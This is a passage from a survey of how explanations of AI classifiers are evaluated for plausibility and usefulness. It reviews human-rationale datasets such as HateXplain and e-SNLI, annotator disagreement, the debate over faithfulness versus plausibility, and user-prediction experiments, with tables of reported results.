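A foul-smelling mushroom with pale spores would reveal which feature the model uses, but none occurs in the data, so the third principle rules the test out. An auditor might well want to run it anyway. For example, if a lender's model uses race, and postcodes in the dataset match race exactly, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that names only the postcode.

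## Plausibility and usefulness to people

Plausibility depends on people's judgment, so it can't be tested with the model alone, as faithfulness can. Usefulness needs a separate test, because people can find an explanation convincing without learning anything from it.

### Marked words, written reasons and ratings

Researchers ask annotators to label each text and mark the words that justify the label. The 2021 dataset HateXplain contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the words they marked serve as rationales. Researchers commonly compare explanations with these words using the ERASER scores: token F1, IoU-F1 and AUPRC.

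Reasons written as sentences need another kind of score. The dataset e-SNLI, from 2018, contains pairs of sentences with explanations of whether the second follows from the first. For example, if a man leans over a pickup truck, it follows that he is touching a truck, and the explanation is that leaning over it implies touching it. Researchers often grade a model's explanation with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human version. BLEU rewards wording more than meaning. If a model wrote that leaning over the truck does not imply touching it, most of the phrases would still match.

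BLEU and similar scores correlate poorly with people's ratings of explanations. Schuff, Adel and colleagues review the evidence in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), starting with the e-SNLI researchers' own finding that BLEU did not reliably reflect human ratings. In a later study of questions about images, the best of ten automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. In another study, the best of eleven reached 0.39, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Noise in the ratings is therefore unlikely to explain the scores' low correlations, although the 0.82 may partly reflect people rating an explanation they like highly on everything.

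Schuff and colleagues then tested overlap scores on HotpotQA, where the rationale is a set of supporting sentences. They recruited 75 crowdworkers, five per system, to rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that combined correct answers with random sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Across twelve-month windows, the correlation between ratings and joint F1, which determines the HotpotQA ranking, also declined and in some cases became negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to developers aiming for a high joint F1. However, each window contains only a few of the ten real systems, so the decline is weak evidence.

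Researchers can ask people directly instead of using these scores, but the result then depends on whom they ask. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes a test in which a clinician read four short extracts from a patient's discharge summary, each chosen by a different model to justify a diagnosis code, and rated each one as informative or not. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that technical terms may convince a layperson to accept a medical explanation that a doctor would recognise as flawed.

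### When annotators disagree

Annotators with the same instructions often mark different words. Muscato and colleagues, whose hate speech classifiers appeared earlier in the comparison of token F1 and AUPRC, studied this in HateXplain and in a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

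| | Annotators per text | Agreement on labels | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Portuguese comments | 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. The lower figure is presumably for the English posts, but the paper labels both figures with the name of the Portuguese dataset.

The usual solution is to keep the words that most annotators marked. In one English post, an attack on people who support immigration, the three annotators marked these words:

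| Annotator | Label | Words marked | F1 against majority | F1 against all marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 0.91 | 0.71 |

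The F1 scores, calculated here from the marked words, are what each annotator would get if their own rationale were graded as an explanation. Annotator 2 scores lowest when the reference is the words that a majority marked, and highest when it includes every word that anyone marked. The majority reference also leaves out "idiot", a word that may be the main reason annotator 2 called the post offensive.

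Muscato and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the disagreement. One was to weight each word by averaging over the annotators. They trained classifiers whose attention weights had to match the human rationales, and then scored those weights for plausibility. These are the results for one training method:

| Rationales used in training | English: token F1 | IoU-F1 | AUPRC | Portuguese: token F1 | IoU-F1 | AUPRC |
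|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's words | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Weighted words | 0.681 | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.429 | 0.814 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.635 | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.373 | 0.694 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that representations that preserve disagreement generally score better. In this table, they do so on two of the three English scores and none of the Portuguese ones. The difference between the datasets makes sense, because a majority vote discards little when annotators mostly agree. The English differences are small, though, and come from a single random seed, so another training run might reverse them.

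The last row is harder to explain. On the English posts, the classifier trained on randomly chosen words had the highest IoU-F1 and almost the same token F1 as the one trained on the majority's words. Either these scores have a high chance level, or annotators had marked many of the random words.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations when a task is subjective. A grader could score an explanation against each annotator separately and keep the best result, as with a prediction that has several abductive explanations. All three annotators in the example would then score 1. The chance level would also rise, because a random explanation could match any of three references instead of just one.

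### Arguments for measuring plausibility

An explanation has to be useful to the person who receives it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a list of all the model's parameters would be completely faithful but too complex to understand. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among their criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

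Comparing explanations with experts' reasons can also expose a faulty model. If a faithful explainer's explanations repeatedly omit what experts consider relevant, the model may be relying on a spurious cue. This is how the dermatologist in the earlier example found that a classifier was using artifacts in photographs of benign lesions.

People may miss such problems if they only glance at the explanations. *Sensible AI* (2022) argues that people tend to settle for a good-enough story. In its example, a radiologist who sees a heat map from a model that relies on spurious correlations may not try to interpret it accurately. An automatic comparison with marked regions can at least flag every image with low overlap, even if the heat map looks reasonable at first sight.

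Annotations can also be reused. Researchers used HateXplain's rationales to train and test new methods in 2022, 2025 and 2026, and HotpotQA has annotated sentences for 113,000 questions. Once the annotations exist, scoring another explainer costs almost nothing, whereas a user study needs new participants. But the saving can be modest. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer in one of their scenarios at $50.

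### Arguments against using it to judge explainers

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness without human judgments of explanation quality. People would have to understand the model to judge whether an explanation is faithful, and if they understood it, they would not need the explanation. Human labels and rationales cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either, because they reflect what people think the model should do.

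In the hate speech study, five raters scored explanations of 40 posts from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and clarity. They saw the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label, but could not test the model. On one post, four of the five gave the top score for faithfulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these scores show only that the raters thought the highlighted words were a likely basis for the prediction.

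Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would never show what the model used.

A second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, adds an ethical objection. The person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. Optimising a system for plausibility serves a different aim from the user's, even when the system's decisions are right.

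Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, also reject plausibility as an objective. In the paper's first version, *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, they called optimising and evaluating for it "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective". "Always" seems too strong if it covers every use of human reasons, because the dermatologist learned something important from low overlap. But she used the overlap to decide which images to examine, whereas choosing the explainer with the highest overlap could have hidden the problem.

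Explanations may lead people to trust a model more than they should. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which can make errors harder to notice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues, from an experiment with a chess-teaching assistant, that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other.

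### Do faithfulness and plausibility conflict?

Plausibility and faithfulness can differ without being opposed. If a model uses the same features that people would, a faithful explanation should also be plausible. In recent results, the two have sometimes conflicted and sometimes improved together.

In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun compares three ways to highlight text as an explanation for tasks such as checking a claim against evidence: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in the claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures and agreed well with human annotations, but they had low comprehensiveness, which was highest for single words.

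This is a trade-off between forms of explanation, so it doesn't show that a more faithful way of choosing single words would be less plausible. Low comprehensiveness is also ambiguous, because other parts of the input may have been enough to produce the same answer.

Sun's thesis includes a similar result for written explanations of why a model is uncertain about a claim. It compares two methods, one that steers the model's attention towards phrase pairs found by an explainer and one that mentions those pairs in the prompt. Steering produced more faithful explanations, but people rated the prompted ones as more helpful. In a separate experiment, however, training models to base their written explanations on highlighted input improved faithfulness, and people slightly preferred the resulting explanations.

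*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) also suggests that explainers can score well on both faithfulness and plausibility. But its reference explanations came from GPT-4, so its plausibility scores measure agreement with a language model rather than with people.

Another difficulty is that explanations can change what people find plausible. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. Participants saw one or both and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Ratings without an argument came from an earlier study:

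| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may raise doubts about it. Different raters could also explain part of the change from the earlier study. They are less likely to explain the gap between the arguments for and against, because both sets of ratings came from the same round of data collection. That gap ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 points across the rows.

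Participants rated the answers, not the explanations, but the results are still relevant to studies that ask people whether an explanation supports a prediction. If an explanation makes a wrong prediction seem more likely to be correct, a high rating may partly reflect how persuasive the explanation is.

### Predicting what the AI will do

Researchers can test an explanation's usefulness by asking people to predict the model's decisions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues did this with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), using explanations whose correctness they controlled.

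Each participant saw a series of curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve had 200 points of random ups and downs, with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The added peak or valley covered 30 points and could be anywhere on the curve. The random part contained similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the explanation, a heat map over the curve, to find the added one.

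Baer and colleagues varied the heat map's correctness by sliding the highlighted area to one side, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added peak or valley. They also added noise at every level to make the heat map look realistic. Since the highlighted area was as long as the reference, 85% correctness corresponds to a precision of about 0.85. Each participant saw only one level and made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without, with the heat map visible throughout.

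| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Participants did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 0.148.

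Participants' accuracy was not detectably lower at 55% than at 70%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more. They see this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors make little difference. But participants at 70% were only 0.044 above guessing, so a drop of 0.10 would have put them below it. Because accuracy had so little room to fall, the result doesn't show that the extra errors were harmless.

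A highlighted area in a random place would cover about 15% of the reference on average, so even the 55% explanations were far above chance. An explainer with a precision of 0.55 would therefore look successful in a benchmark, yet these participants could do almost nothing with its explanations. Other kinds of errors might matter less. For example, highlighting scattered irrelevant points might leave the peak or valley easier to recognise than moving the whole highlighted area.

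Fully correct explanations did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, so the descriptions probably understate what people knew.

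People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When explanations were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when explanations were fully correct. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their own accuracy when the explanations were fully correct. At the other levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly near zero.

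Baer and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the less correct ones were useless or misleading. The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so an explanation could not be right about the AI and wrong about the task. The experiment therefore can't show whether people benefit more from an explanation that matches the reference or one that matches the model when the two differ.

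Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on real image classifiers, using six explainers and three tasks, and included a group without explanations. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without seeing heat maps, so that an explanation couldn't give away the answer.

| Task | Average accuracy without explanations | With the best explainer | Explainers significantly better than none |
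|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 3 of 6 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0 of 6 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and heat maps made this much easier to discover. Another group, who saw heat maps unrelated to the model, did slightly worse than people without explanations on two of the tasks and slightly better on the third.

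Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion score and found that it had at most a weak relationship with usefulness, possibly a negative one. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the curves, because the explainers also differed in how their heat maps looked, and the deletion score has the flaws described earlier. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by changing only the position of the highlighted area.

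The similarity of the two classes predicted usefulness better. Explanations helped less when the highlighted parts of the images looked alike in both classes, as they did for the foxes. Knowing that a classifier uses an animal's ears does not tell people whether it responds to pointed or round ones. The participants who saw the curves had a similar problem, since even a perfect heat map showed them where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley. A higher overlap score would not help with this, because it measures only whether the explanation highlights the right place.
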